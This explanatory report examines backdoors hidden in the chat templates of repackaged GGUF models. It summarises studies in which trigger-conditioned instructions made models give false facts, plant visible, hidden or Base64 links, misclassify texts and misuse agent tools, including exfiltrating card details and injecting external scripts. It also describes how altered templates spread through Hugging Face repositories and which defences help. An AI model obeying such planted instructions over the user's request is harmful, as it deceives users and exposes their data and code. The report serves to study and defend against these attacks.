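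The reply from `/completion` does not follow the usual format for chat applications, so the developer may have to write code that recognises tool calls. The filter also has to separate text that belongs in the prompt from text that doesn't, since ordinary templates add instructions too. One solution is to run the provider's template on the same messages and compare the two results. The application has to make this comparison for every request, because a template can be written to alter the prompt only when a trigger appears.

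Recording prompts is easier, but it helps only afterwards. Debian's manual page lists a debugging option, off by default, that saves each prompt to a folder. An operator who suspects a model could use it to see what the model received in a particular conversation. The records would also contain whatever users had typed, including private information, so they would need protection.

### Controls that do not depend on the prompt

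An operator can also avoid running the repackager's template by starting llama-server or vLLM with the provider's template, which the server then uses for chat instead of the one in the downloaded file. This works only if the operator has a trustworthy copy that suits the model. Someone using a privately modified model may not have one, and a well-meant replacement can introduce new faults, as the Gemma 4 case shows.

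Other controls limit what the model can do after it has read a bad instruction. llama-server has experimental built-in tools that let a model read and change files and run commands. Debian's manual page lists these tools as off by default and warns against enabling them in untrusted environments. Once enabled, they run directly on the host computer unless the operator chooses a container, which separates them from the rest of the system.

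These settings matter even if the template runs in a perfect sandbox. The sandbox prevents the template from running a command, but the template can still add instructions for the model to request one. If the command tool is on, the server will carry out the request. Leaving the tool off would prevent this. Fixing CVE-2024-34359 or CVE-2026-5760 would not help, because reaching the host through the model doesn't require a flaw in the template engine.

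How much such limits help depends on the instruction. In the web-browsing test by Fogel and colleagues, the altered template contained an instruction for an agent to send card details to an outside server by running JavaScript in the browser. An agent without permission to run JavaScript could not have followed that instruction as written. A network rule that allowed connections only to the shop's own site would have blocked the transfer. A confirmation request might also have stopped it, if the request had shown the actual destination and data and the user had read them before agreeing.

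The researchers' test of a coding agent is a harder case. The template contained an instruction to add a link to an outside script to any web page the agent produced. Writing web pages was the agent's job, so removing its permission to write files would have made it useless. Restricting its network access would not have helped, because a visitor's browser fetches the script after the developer publishes the page. A developer who reviewed the changed lines could have found the link. The agent's summary included only the legitimate changes, so a confirmation step that showed only the summary would not have revealed the link.

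The agent tests covered defences that change the prompt, not limits on tools or networks, so they do not measure how much damage such limits would prevent. These limits would probably work as they do against any other misbehaving agent, because they act on the model's request, whatever led to it.

A template can cause harm without the model taking any action. If the template includes an instruction to give a wrong date or name the wrong city, the model uses no tool and makes no network connection, so the user has nothing to approve. The reply looks like any other, and only someone who already knows the facts or checks them elsewhere will notice the error.

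## What altered templates make models do

Fogel and colleagues tested whether instructions hidden in altered templates could make models give wrong facts, add an attacker's links to their answers or misuse tools. *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such instructions could make models misclassify texts. Most of the attacks worked, but success rates varied a lot between models and tasks.

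The study by Fogel and colleagues grew out of a demonstration on a single model, which Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security presented at a security conference in 2025. Fogel met Omer Hofman of Fujitsu Research of Europe there. According to Pillar Security, Hofman's team supplied the evaluation methods and the infrastructure for about 72,000 queries. Pillar sells a product that scans for malicious GGUF files, so it benefits if customers take the danger seriously. But the researchers have released their code and raw results, so others can check the figures.

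### An ordinary template with one more condition

Fogel and colleagues altered each model's normal template by adding a condition. In the notation used earlier, T is the original template and *m* is a conversation. Let *s* be the hidden instruction, and let *m* + *s* be the same conversation with *s* added to the system message. The altered template T′ then works like this:

```
T′(m) = T(m + s)   if m contains the trigger
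T′(m) = T(m)       otherwise
```

The template checks for the trigger before the model reads anything. If the trigger is missing, the model receives the same text the original template would produce, so it should give the same answer. This makes the change hard to notice in everyday use. For model families whose format has no system message, the researchers put the instruction just before the user's message.

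The researchers tested the clean and altered templates, each with and without the trigger, to separate the template's effect from the trigger's. The table shows how often three models answered factual questions correctly in llama.cpp.

| Model | Clean template, no trigger | Clean template, trigger | Altered template, no trigger | Altered template, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0% | 95.0% | 95.8% | 7.2% |
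| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 94.6% | 92.2% | 9.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.8% | 88.6% | 86.0% | 2.6% |

Accuracy collapsed only when the model used the altered template and the prompt contained the trigger, a polite request for a precise answer. With the clean template, the same request raised accuracy by two or three percentage points in two of the models and lowered it by one point in the third. The wording of the request could easily have caused these changes.

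Without the trigger, the altered template changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. By the definition above, it should have changed nothing, because the researchers had the models always choose the most likely next token. The small differences could come from a stray space in the altered template or from slight variations in the computer's arithmetic.

### Wrong facts

The full test covered eighteen open-weight models from seven families, with roughly 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each condition, every model answered 500 questions from SQuAD, a public set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers.

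Average accuracy fell from 89.6% with the clean template and no trigger to 14.8% with the altered template and the trigger. Every model became less accurate. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 97.2% to 0.2%. Qwen3-4B was the least affected and still answered 67.6% of the questions correctly.

The researchers report an average change of 1.7 points across the two harmless conditions (the trigger alone or the altered template alone). For each model, they list the larger of the two changes. These larger changes average 2.1 points, and the highest was 6 points, for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

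Llama-3.1-8B named Canberra as the capital of Australia with the clean template but Sydney with the altered one. With the altered template, it also named Aldous Huxley as the author of *1984* and said that Nikola Tesla arrived in the United States in 1881 rather than 1884. The wrong answers were as fluent and confident as the right ones.

The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the usual pattern. The accuracy figures measure how often the models were wrong, but not how often a reader would have believed the errors. Many people would notice the mistake about Huxley, but few would notice that the date of Tesla's arrival was off by three years.

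### Planted links

In the second test, the hidden instruction was to include a particular web address in the answer. The trigger was a request for references where relevant, so a link would not look out of place. The researchers tried three forms of the address:

- a visible link in the answer
- a link inside an HTML comment, which a browser does not display
- a link in Base64, an encoding that turns text into an unreadable string of letters and digits

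Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer contained the address. No model produced it in any of the three harmless conditions. When the altered template and the trigger were both present, success rates averaged about 90% for visible links, 81% for hidden ones and roughly two-thirds for encoded ones. An encoded address is harmless until a person or program decodes it.

These averages explain why accounts of the study differ. The abstract of an earlier version, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, reports success rates above 80%, which matches the average across all three forms. Pillar Security reports rates above 90%, which matches only the average for visible links.

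The paper's main text gives 500 inputs per condition, but its statistical intervals for the link tests are based on 200 or 100. According to the appendix, each model received 500 link questions, of which 200 were for visible links, 200 for hidden links and 100 for encoded ones. This matches Pillar's figure of 72,000 queries, which is eighteen models times four conditions times 1,000 questions (500 about facts and 500 for links).

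All eighteen success rates for encoded links are multiples of 20%, and all eighteen for hidden links are multiples of 5%. Separate tests with 100 and 200 different questions would almost never give such round numbers. The researchers may have rounded the rates, or the tests may have contained far fewer distinct cases than the totals. Either way, the results for these two forms are less precise than their published intervals. The rates for visible links do not have this pattern.

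When both tests were repeated on three models in Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, the results under attack differed from those in llama.cpp by less than five percentage points on average. The largest gap was nine points, for links from Llama-3.1-8B in vLLM.

### Agents with tools

An agent can act on a hidden instruction immediately, whereas a wrong answer does harm only if someone relies on it. Fogel and colleagues tested three models on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents carry out simulated tasks in banking, office work, Slack and travel. A request to complete the task carefully triggered the hidden instruction, which directed the agent to use its tools for the attacker, for example by sending money to the attacker's account.

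| Model | Attack succeeded | User's task done: clean template, no trigger | User's task done: altered template, no trigger | User's task done: altered template, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 35.0% | 31.7% | 15.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 54.4% | 51.1% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 58.2% | 50.8% | 42.7% |

Success also depended on the kind of task. The attack on Mistral-8B worked in 78.6% of the banking trials but only 22.3% of the travel trials. Without the trigger, no model served the attacker's goal in more than 0.8% of trials in any area.

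All three models completed fewer of the user's tasks with the altered template, even without the trigger. The researchers consider the loss negligible and attribute the differences mainly to small samples and variation between runs. They may be right, but they also state in their appendix that repeated runs on the same hardware produce identical outputs. The evidence that a dormant template has no effect on ordinary work is therefore weaker for agents than for factual questions.

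The second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, gave more uneven results. In about 400 trials per model, the attack succeeded 83.0% of the time for Mistral-8B, compared with 1.7% with a clean template and no trigger. The rate for GPT-OSS-20B was 33.5%, but that model made the tool calls that count as a success in 17.2% of trials with no attack, so about half of its apparent successes might have happened anyway. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 6.2% to 15.8%.

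The researchers also tried three defences that come with this benchmark. Putting marks around outside material lowered the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B only from 83.0% to 78.7%, and a reminder of the user's task lowered it to 82.0%. The warning mentioned earlier, against following injected instructions, cut the rate to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its useful tasks. The same warning lowered the rate for GPT-OSS-20B to 23.5% and did not help Qwen3-8B. The paper's abstract describes the attack as bypassing every tested defence. None of them stopped it, but this description leaves out how much the warning reduced the attack's success against Mistral-8B.

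### Two explanations for Qwen3-8B

Fogel and colleagues read the records of failed attacks on Qwen3-8B in AgentDojo to find out whether its low attack success rate meant that models that reason before acting are safer. In about 46% of the failures, the model's reasoning addressed the user's task but not the hidden instruction. In another 28%, the model ran out of tokens before calling any tool. In 15%, it tried to follow the instruction but got the attacker's account number wrong.

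The researchers attribute the low rate to difficulty carrying out the instruction, not to a safety property. They note that Qwen3-8B rarely refused openly. In every successful attack, its reasoning also mentioned the hidden instruction and prioritized it.

Their explanation fits the failures involving the token limit and the account numbers well, since a longer allowance or an easier number would probably remove them. If they had all succeeded, the overall rate would have been about 54%, still below the other two models' rates. The explanation fits the largest group of failures less well, because an agent that concentrates on the user's request and ignores the attacker's has resisted the attack, even if it never recognised it.

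The comparison between the models was also unequal. The hidden instruction gave Mistral-8B and GPT-OSS-20B the details of the tool call, but Qwen3-8B had to work them out. The researchers expect that giving Qwen3-8B these details would close much of the gap, which is reasonable but needs testing.

### A shop, a web page and a package

The researchers also tried the attack on the web-browsing and coding agents described earlier. In four trials, they asked the web-browsing agent, which used Qwen3-14B, to buy two items from a mock shop and gave it payment details. The checkout form, which contained labels for the card number and security code, triggered the attack, so the user did not have to type a particular phrase. The researchers' server received six pieces of payment data, including the card number, expiry date and security code.

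In three further trials with the same template, the agent only had to research T-shirts and recommend one. It never reached the checkout, and the server received nothing. The shop ran on the researchers' own computer and the card details were invented. The template's file name suggests that the researchers had switched off the model's reasoning, so the demonstration may not show how the model would behave with reasoning on.

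The coding agent was OpenHands, using a model called CodeScout-14B. When the user asked the agent to make a web application ready for production, the hidden instruction led it to add the outside script described earlier. The script sent the researchers session data from an analytics service and an access token for the code editor. The researchers ran five trials with the trigger and five without it.

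Four or five trials can show that an attack is possible but are too few to give a reliable success rate. Each demonstration also used only one model and a trigger the researchers chose to suit the task. The shopping case still adds to the benchmark results by showing that a trigger can come from a web page. Avoiding suspicious phrases would not protect a user against such a template.

Fogel and Hofman later attacked another coding agent, opencode. According to the abstract of their November 2026 talk, published by OWASP (2026), a software security organisation, the altered template made the agent install an attacker's package during an ordinary task. The agent had the developer's access rights, so the package could reach the developer's credentials and any code the developer published. The abstract gives no success rate. The talk extends the same researchers' earlier work to a new agent,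 so it does not independently confirm that work.

### Leaving the condition to the model

Wang and colleagues at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China provide separate evidence that models follow instructions hidden in a template. Unlike the template used by Fogel and colleagues, theirs adds the same instruction to every conversation. The instruction tells the model to give a particular label to any text that includes the trigger, so the model itself has to detect the trigger. In the notation above, T′(*m*) is always T(*m* + *s*), and the condition is part of *s*.

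The experiments used five classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or a text message is spam. The trigger, placed at the start of the text, was either a meaningless two-letter string or an ordinary sentence about having watched a film. Each prompt contained four correct examples for every label. The table gives average success rates for six open-weight models and three that the paper counts as closed-source.

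| Task | Labels | Chance | Open models, short trigger | Open models, sentence trigger | Closed models, short trigger | Closed models, sentence trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 50% | 88% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Text messages | 2 | 50% | 89% | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| News topics | 4 | 25% | 76% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Encyclopedia topics | 14 | 7% | 58% | 56% | 99.9% | 99.97% |
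| Product reviews | 6 | 17% | 43% | 36% | 97% | 96% |

The success rate expected by chance is above zero because the attacker's label is already correct for some texts. Film reviews have two labels, so half the texts belong under the attacker's label and the attack can change only the other half. A rate of 88% is therefore less impressive for film reviews than it would be for encyclopedia topics, which have more labels.

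The researchers also compared their method with an older one, which shows the model one to three examples of the trigger with the wrong label. The older method often did little better than chance. For film reviews and the short trigger, three such examples gave a success rate of 52.3% with Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 99.6% for the altered template.

The attack was much less reliable on product reviews. Mistral-Small chose the attacker's label for 16.6% of them with the short trigger and 5.7% with the sentence, which is no better than chance. Wang and colleagues observe that success tends to fall as the number of labels rises, but this does not explain why the attack succeeded less often on product reviews than on encyclopedia topics, which have more than twice as many labels. Their other suggestion, that less capable models lose track of the instruction in long texts, fits better, since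 the product reviews were the longest texts, averaging 92 words.

An instruction that is always present can also affect conversations without the trigger. Accuracy in these conversations changed little for most models and tasks, but Mistral-Small's accuracy on text messages fell from 77.3% to 51.8% with the instruction for the short trigger, while Yi-34B's rose from 82.5% to 90.3%. A template that checks for the trigger itself avoids such side effects because it doesn't change the prompt until the trigger appears.

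Further tests with Llama-3.1-70B showed other weaknesses of relying on the model to detect the trigger. The attack worked best when the trigger was at the end of the text and worst when it was in the middle, whereas a program that searches for an exact phrase would find it equally well anywhere. Repeating the two letters to make a longer trigger generally improved ordinary accuracy, perhaps because the model less often mistook part of a normal word for the trigger.

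On the other hand, a model could judge conditions too vague for a simple text search, such as whether a user sounds worried, though Wang and colleagues did not test this. Their method also puts the instruction in every finished prompt, which makes it easier to find for anyone who records those prompts. An instruction that the template adds only after a trigger could be missing from thousands of recorded prompts. Nevertheless, most of the altered templates in both studies passed the automated checks that the researchers tried.

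The researchers could not edit the templates of the services running Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, the three models in the closed group, so they put the same instruction in the system message themselves. The high success rates therefore show how these models responded to the instruction, but not that a repackager could attack the services in this way.

### Why capable models may be easier to misuse

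Fogel and colleagues argue that template backdoors work because models behave as they were trained to. The hidden instruction arrives in the system message, so a model that follows its operator more faithfully would also follow the attacker more faithfully. Wang and colleagues found some evidence that the instruction's position matters. With Llama-3.1-70B, their instruction worked better in the system message than in the user's message for all five tasks.

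Fogel and colleagues compared how often models produced the planted links with the models' scores on SORRY-Bench, which tests whether models refuse unsafe requests. Five models with high scores produced the links in 92% to 100% of trials. This is weak evidence that a model's ability to follow instructions affects how often it produces the links, because the comparison includes no low-scoring models and SORRY-Bench measures only refusals, which are one part of following instructions. The researchers say that they have not shown causation.

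Their test of factual answers offers better evidence. Within three families, larger models gave fewer correct answers under attack:

| Family | Correct answers under attack, by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1B: 19.2%; 3B: 10.2%; 8B: 7.2%; 70B: 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3B: 17.2%; 7B: 9.8%; 72B: 2.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 2B: 11.0%; 9B: 5.2%; 27B: 4.6% |

The pattern fits the argument, since larger models usually follow complicated instructions better. Some of the smallest models also had lower accuracy before the attack, so they lost an even smaller share of their correct answers than the table suggests. Llama-3.2-1B lost about 73% of its correct answers, while Llama-3.1-70B lost nearly all of them.

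The Qwen3 models fit this pattern less well. Qwen3-4B is newer and slightly larger than Qwen2.5-3B, yet it answered 67.6% of the questions correctly under attack, against 17.2% for the older model. Qwen3-8B answered 29.6% correctly. Both Qwen3 models included the visible link in every triggered trial, so they could follow hidden instructions. Other parts of their training may conflict with an instruction to state falsehoods but not with one to add a link, though neither study tested this.

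None of the eighteen models dates from 2026, and sixteen have 27 billion parameters or fewer, so it is hard to predict how the newest models would respond. A more capable model might follow a hidden instruction more reliably, or it might be better at recognising that the instruction works against the user. Training a model to resist such instructions without side effects would be difficult, because it would still have to accept unusual but legitimate instructions from its operator.

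### Templates that strengthen refusals

A provider can also use a template to make a model safer. Fogel and colleagues wrote a template that removes formatting markers from the user's message and places the rest in a block labelled as untrusted. Like llama.cpp's input marking, this guards against forged markers. Alongside the template, they used a system message to instruct the model to refuse requests for help with harmful or illegal activities.

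The researchers tested seven models, one from each family, on 100 malicious prompts, all jailbreaks meant to make a model break its safety rules. They also asked the models 100 ordinary questions from SQuAD to see whether the changes made them refuse harmless requests.

| Model | Malicious prompts refused: no additions | Safety message only | Safety template only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 29% | 39% | 29% | 46% |
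| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 80% | 84% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84% | 87% | 93% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 46% | 47% | 53% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56% | 73% | 70% | 63% |
| Phi-3.1-mini | 63% | 71% | 73% | 79% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 72% | 73% | 84% | 88% |

The researchers report an average improvement of 12.5% from using both the template and the safety message. Averaging the individual results gives an increase of about 12 percentage points, from 61% to 73%. The template alone raised the average to 69%, slightly more than the safety message did. For Llama-3.1-70B, however, the combination was less effective than either addition alone. With only 100 malicious prompts, differences of a few points for a single model may be due to chance.

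The models refused none of the ordinary questions, except for one refused by GPT-OSS-20B with both additions. But factual questions are an easy test, because few models would mistake them for dangerous requests. A better test would include harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how a poison affects the body or how to kill a computer process. The experiment also did not measure whether labelling every user message as untrusted made the models worse at following legitimate requests.

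## How repackaged models reach users

An altered template affects only people who download a file containing it. Several people may handle the file between the provider's release and the user's computer, and few of them are well placed to notice a change.

### From the release to the user's computer

Suppose a small firm wants to run a new model on an office computer. The provider has published the weights at full precision, with the template in a small text file beside them. The provider can revise the template, but the repository's history records every change. Many developers also use the template, so one of them would probably notice a strange instruction fairly soon.

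The full release is too large for the firm's computer, so the firm looks for a quantized copy. To make one, a repackager converts the release to GGUF and then produces smaller files at several levels of quantization, each with its own copy of the template. These copies should be identical, but the format doesn't require it. The repackager can edit the template before the conversion or in any of the finished files, and nobody else sees this work.

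After the upload, other people may copy the file again. Fogel (2025), in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, notes that companies often copy public models into private collections, where a careless or malicious employee could alter them. Copies can also outlast the original. According to KIberblick's German article *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), one of the malicious files found in November 2026 was still available from Ollama on 29 November, after Hugging Face had disabled the repositories. Its Ollama page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick recognised the file by its checksum, a short value computed from a file's contents, without downloading the model.

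The last step is the local application. Fogel reports that LM Studio doesn't display templates on its screen for finding models and loads whatever template comes with the file without a warning. According to the PyPI page for ggufdoctor, the template checker mentioned earlier, when a user imports a GGUF file, Ollama 0.33.2 by default compares the embedded template with 37 known ones and, if one is close enough, substitutes one of its own 19 templates. Otherwise it runs the embedded template in llama.cpp's engine, as it did for nine of the ten real templates that come with ggufdoctor. A template with a long hidden instruction would probably match none of the known ones and run as written. If earlier versions worked the same way, this would explain why the altered templates in the tests by Fogel and colleagues worked in Ollama.

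| Stage | Who can change the template | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's release | The provider | Developers who read the text file or its history |
| Conversion and quantization | The repackager | Nobody else |
| Repository on a hub | The repackager, at any later time | Users who compare the file with the provider's template |
| Copy on another hub or in a company's collection | Whoever makes or manages the copy | Users who know which file it came from |
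| Local application | The application, or the person who configures it | Users who inspect the finished prompt |

A survey by ggufdoctor's developer gives some idea of how often a repackaged model's prompt differs from the original's. It covered the 400 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face on 3 September 2026, with at most two from any publisher. The program could compare 185 of them with the original models, and PyPI lists 26 (14%) that produced a different prompt in at least one test conversation. For 20 of the 26, the prompt differed in conversations involving tools. For four, it differed only in those conversations, so users who didn't use tools would not have noticed. One of the four was Qwen's own GGUF release of Qwen2.5-3B, so even a provider's own conversion may not match its original.

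Repackagers often have honest reasons to edit a template, so these differences are not evidence of tampering. But the survey used a fixed set of ten conversations, so it would almost certainly have missed a template that changes the prompt only after a trigger.

For the other 215 repositories, the program had nothing to compare. Of these, 71 named no original model and 59 named one that was no longer on the hub. Another 23 had originals behind a licence agreement, 21 had originals without a template, and the rest were not chat models. To check a repository in the first two groups by hand, 130 in all, a user would have to identify the original or find a copy of it elsewhere.

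### How many files there are

Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face in April 2026. GGUF accounted for about 89.5% of the quantized models on the site. The files contained 3,130 distinct templates, roughly one for every 58 repositories, so most repackagers use the same template as many others. A small team could read all the distinct templates.

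A newer count comes from the scan that uncovered the malicious files. It covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November, according to Düzgün (2026) in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that 226,310 of them, about 7%, were GGUF repositories.

| Date in 2026 | GGUF repositories | Other figures | Source |
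|---|---|---|---|
| January | 156,838 | about 219,000 files from more than 2,500 accounts | Splunk |
| April | about 180,000 | over 1.8 million files, 3,130 distinct templates | Fogel and colleagues |
| 26 November | 226,310 | 2.56 petabytes of weights | Faisal |

The number of repositories seems fairly reliable. In January, Pillar Security counted over 180,000 quantized models, and roughly 88% of them, or about 158,000, were in GGUF, which is close to Splunk's figure. By late November the number had grown by about 44%.

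The file counts are harder to reconcile. Splunk's figures average 1.4 files per repository, and those of Fogel and colleagues average ten. The number of files can hardly have grown eightfold in three months while the number of repositories grew by 15%, so Splunk probably left out many files. The November figure also averages only about 11 gigabytes per repository, which is low for ten files unless most are small.

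### Names, downloads and trending lists

The firm is unlikely to read a template before choosing a file. It will probably search for the model's name and look at each copy's publisher and download count. Fogel and colleagues describe high download counts as an informal sign of safety in this community. A file with many users does have more people who might notice a fault, but few of them will notice a template that changes the prompt only after a trigger. The count itself may also be false.

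A fake copy of an OpenAI model showed how misleading these signs can be. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found a malicious imitation on Hugging Face under the account "Open-OSS". The genuine model was under "openai".

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the imitation repository's description matched OpenAI's almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a script from the repository. The script appeared to load a model, then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it. On Windows, this installed a program that stole browser passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.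 On other systems, the command failed without an error message. The attack did not use the chat template.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers the numbers almost certainly inflated. All but ten of the accounts that liked the repository had names in one of two patterns: 504 combined a first name, a surname and digits, and 153 combined an adjective, a noun and digits.

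This is strong evidence that most of the likes were fake. HiddenLayer doesn't break down the downloads in the same way, but real users are unlikely to have downloaded an unknown account's copy that often when OpenAI offered the original on the same site. The false figures may well have led some people to download it, and nobody knows how many of them ran the script.

Some of the accounts that liked the repository also followed another account, which had uploaded six repositories on 24 April with a nearly identical script. Several used the names of well-known models, such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma, and five included GGUF. A repository's owner can give it any name, so a familiar model name does not identify the publisher. The account name is better evidence, but only if the user already knows the right account.

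An account's age isn't a reliable sign that it can be trusted either. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign from late November 2026 that led users to password-stealing software. The attackers published 3,501 demonstration pages on Hugging Face from 175 accounts, most of them created the previous year. On GitHub, a site for sharing software, their accounts gave one another about 340,000 stars (similar to likes), roughly 200 per repository.

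Even a download count that nobody has inflated doesn't show that a file is safe. As Düzgün points out, Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, although the article's title describes 2,428 downloads as "2400+ Victims". One person may download a file many times, and an automated system may fetch it every time the system starts. The firm can infer from a high count that people wanted the model, but not that anyone checked the template. In the ggufdoctor survey, repositories with a different prompt made up 14% of those compared, but 27% when weighted by downloads. A few very popular repositories could account for this, but the result doesn't support the idea that popular files are closer to the original.

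A clean security scan can be just as reassuring. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several models with altered templates to Hugging Face, whose scanners look for known malware and files that run code when a program loads them. They say none of the scans raised a warning, and provide a screenshot for one model, a version of Microsoft's Phi-4, as evidence. They later removed all the models from the site. In the abstract OWASP published for their November talk, Fogel and Hofman say that a copied description, the metadata display and a clean scan together make Hugging Face seem to vouch for a file with an unchecked template.

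### The template shown on the page

Hugging Face displays a chat template on the page of a GGUF repository, so the firm could read it before downloading. In July 2025, however, Fogel reported that the page showed only the template from the first GGUF file. A repackager could leave that file clean and alter the template in another one, such as the medium-sized version that most people choose, and even a careful reader of the page would not see the change.

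Fogel demonstrated this with Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The page showed an ordinary template, and the model answered requests for jokes and general advice normally. The altered template added a script only when a user asked for a web page. Phi-4-mini suited the demonstration because it needs a special template to call tools, so an unfamiliar template would not surprise users.

The page lets users open each file's metadata separately, which is how the article's own screenshots show the altered template. Users still have to know that the files may differ and open the right one, but Fogel goes a little too far in describing such changes as completely invisible to a normal review.

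The mismatch was probably still possible in 2026. Hugging Face told Pillar Security in June 2025 that it planned no immediate change. The best later evidence is a notice on Hugging Face's Chat Template Editor, still there in July 2026, that the site returns the template of an arbitrary GGUF file. The notice concerns the interface that other programs use, and the repository page may select its template differently. If the page uses the same source, an attacker could not be sure it would show a particular file's template, and readers could not tell which file the template came from.

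No large search has found anyone using this trick, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Splunk compared the templates that repositories presented with the ones inside the files, and the mismatches had ordinary explanations, such as a difference in style or a template meant for another runtime. But Splunk says its metadata came from roughly 156,000 files, about as many as there were repositories. If it read only one file from each repository, it could have missed altered templates in the others, where Fogel suggests an attacker would put them.

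A repository page can also be misleading when everyone involved is honest. In the case discussed earlier, the page showed the model's full template, but Hugging Face sent Ollama users a less complete one of only 159 bytes. The user who posted about this reported the same problem with models from several large repackagers.

### Changes after a model has become popular

The owner of a repository can replace its files at any time. The name, likes and download count stay the same, so a new file keeps the reputation of the one it replaced. Owners need this ability to correct faults, as Unsloth did when Google revised the Gemma 4 template. But an attacker can also publish a clean file and change the template once people have started to download it. Düzgün reports that an account called Mir2k altered the templates of two models after uploading them.

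The firm can protect itself from later changes by fixing its download to one revision. Hugging Face records each change to a repository under an identifier, a long string of letters and digits computed from the contents. Download programs fetch the latest version by default, but if the firm specifies an identifier, it will get the files exactly as they were at that revision.

Fixing the revision is most useful when the firm downloads a model repeatedly, for example to set up new computers or to restart a service that keeps no local copy. A file already on a disk does not change when the repository does. Fixing the revision also makes a review of the template more useful, because the firm will keep getting the text it has read.

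If the template was already malicious when the firm chose the revision, pinning that revision means the firm will receive the malicious version every time. Pinning also doesn't solve the mismatch between the page and the file, since one revision can contain a dozen files with different templates. The firm has to read the template in the file it intends to use.

The Mir2k files show the benefit and the limit of fixing a download to one revision. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), copies downloaded before 26 November had clean templates but already contained a hidden Windows program. A firm that had fixed its download to an early revision would still have had the program on its disks, but it would have avoided the altered template, which made the model ask users to run a command that started the program.

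This precaution does not cover files outside the repository. The script in the fake Privacy Filter repository fetched its command from another website, and HiddenLayer notes that the attackers could therefore change the malware without changing the repository. Two people who ran the script from the same revision on different days could receive different programs. A chat template does not normally fetch anything itself, but it can contain an instruction for an agent to do so, with the same result.

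A fixed revision may also disappear. If the owner deletes the repository or the hub disables it, the identifier no longer works, and only people who kept a copy still have the file. In the ggufdoctor survey, 59 repositories had stated originals that were no longer on the hub, which suggests that this happens fairly often. The hub removes malicious files deliberately, but removal also makes it harder to find out later what they contained.

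The main drawback of pinning a download to one revision is that the firm no longer receives fixes automatically. If it had pinned a Gemma 4 download before Unsloth's update, it would have kept the old template until someone changed the revision identifier. The firm also needs to reread the template each time it moves to a newer revision.

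## Malicious templates found in public repositories

Three searches of Hugging Face in 2026 found 0, 24 and 5 malicious templates. The searches looked for different things, and only the last found clear attacks on the public.

### Splunk's survey

In 2025, Pillar Security demonstrated that a template could hide instructions. In January 2026, Splunk collected metadata from roughly 156,000 GGUF files to find out whether anyone was doing this outside a laboratory. The metadata come first in a file, so the scanner requested only about the first 20 megabytes of each. The total was about three terabytes, a small fraction of the size of the complete files.

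Most files contained the same few entries. Removing duplicates left about 1,200 distinct records, and further comparison reduced these to roughly 50 chat templates for a person to inspect. The main warning sign was a mismatch between a file's template and the one the repository displayed, but the mismatches proved harmless.

Splunk also looked at rarer kinds of template. Five distinct templates for tool use contained open instructions about formats, such as which names to use for data types. Templates that set the beginning of the model's reply came from mradermacher, a large group of repackagers, and contained nothing unusual. Splunk concluded that malicious templates were a "plausible but currently unexploited" risk.

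The search behind this conclusion was narrower than it appears from the number of files. Pillar Security counted around 2,600 models with distinct templates in the same month, about fifty times as many as Splunk selected for inspection. Splunk may have had good reasons to exclude the others, but it describes the selection only as aggregation and comparison.

The mismatch test also detects only concealment, so it misses a malicious template that the attacker lets the repository page show. In a repository with only one GGUF file, the template on the page and the one in the file will usually match anyway, because Hugging Face takes the displayed template from that file.

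### Code and hidden instructions

*Canary*, a second audit from 2026, covered about 185,000 models and more than 130,000 templates. Its software breaks each template into statements and applies fixed rules to them, without running the template or reading the weights. One rule flags conditions that depend on what the user typed, and another flags instructions that the template adds when such a condition is met.

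The audit lists 24 templates as dangerous. Twenty contained code meant to take control of the host computer. The other four ran no code but added hidden instructions or otherwise changed what the model would say. The clearest case inserted a link into the conversation, with an instruction not to reveal why the model had chosen it. This closely resembles the planted links that Fogel and colleagues tested, but the repository's name begins with "test", so its owner may have been experimenting.

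The twenty templates with code raise an older concern. A project described on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, had already searched public GGUF files for templates that could run code. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT GGUF 101* describes a scanner check for the same danger, and *GGUF SSTI*, from the security company JFrog, links it to the old llama-cpp-python flaw. SGLang has since had a similar flaw, but these twenty files pose little risk to most people with an up-to-date runtime. The four templates with hidden instructions can work without a flaw of this kind.

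The developer of Canary reports no false positives but calls the tool's findings prompts for review, not verdicts. Even if all 24 templates are dangerous, that does not show how many others the rules missed.

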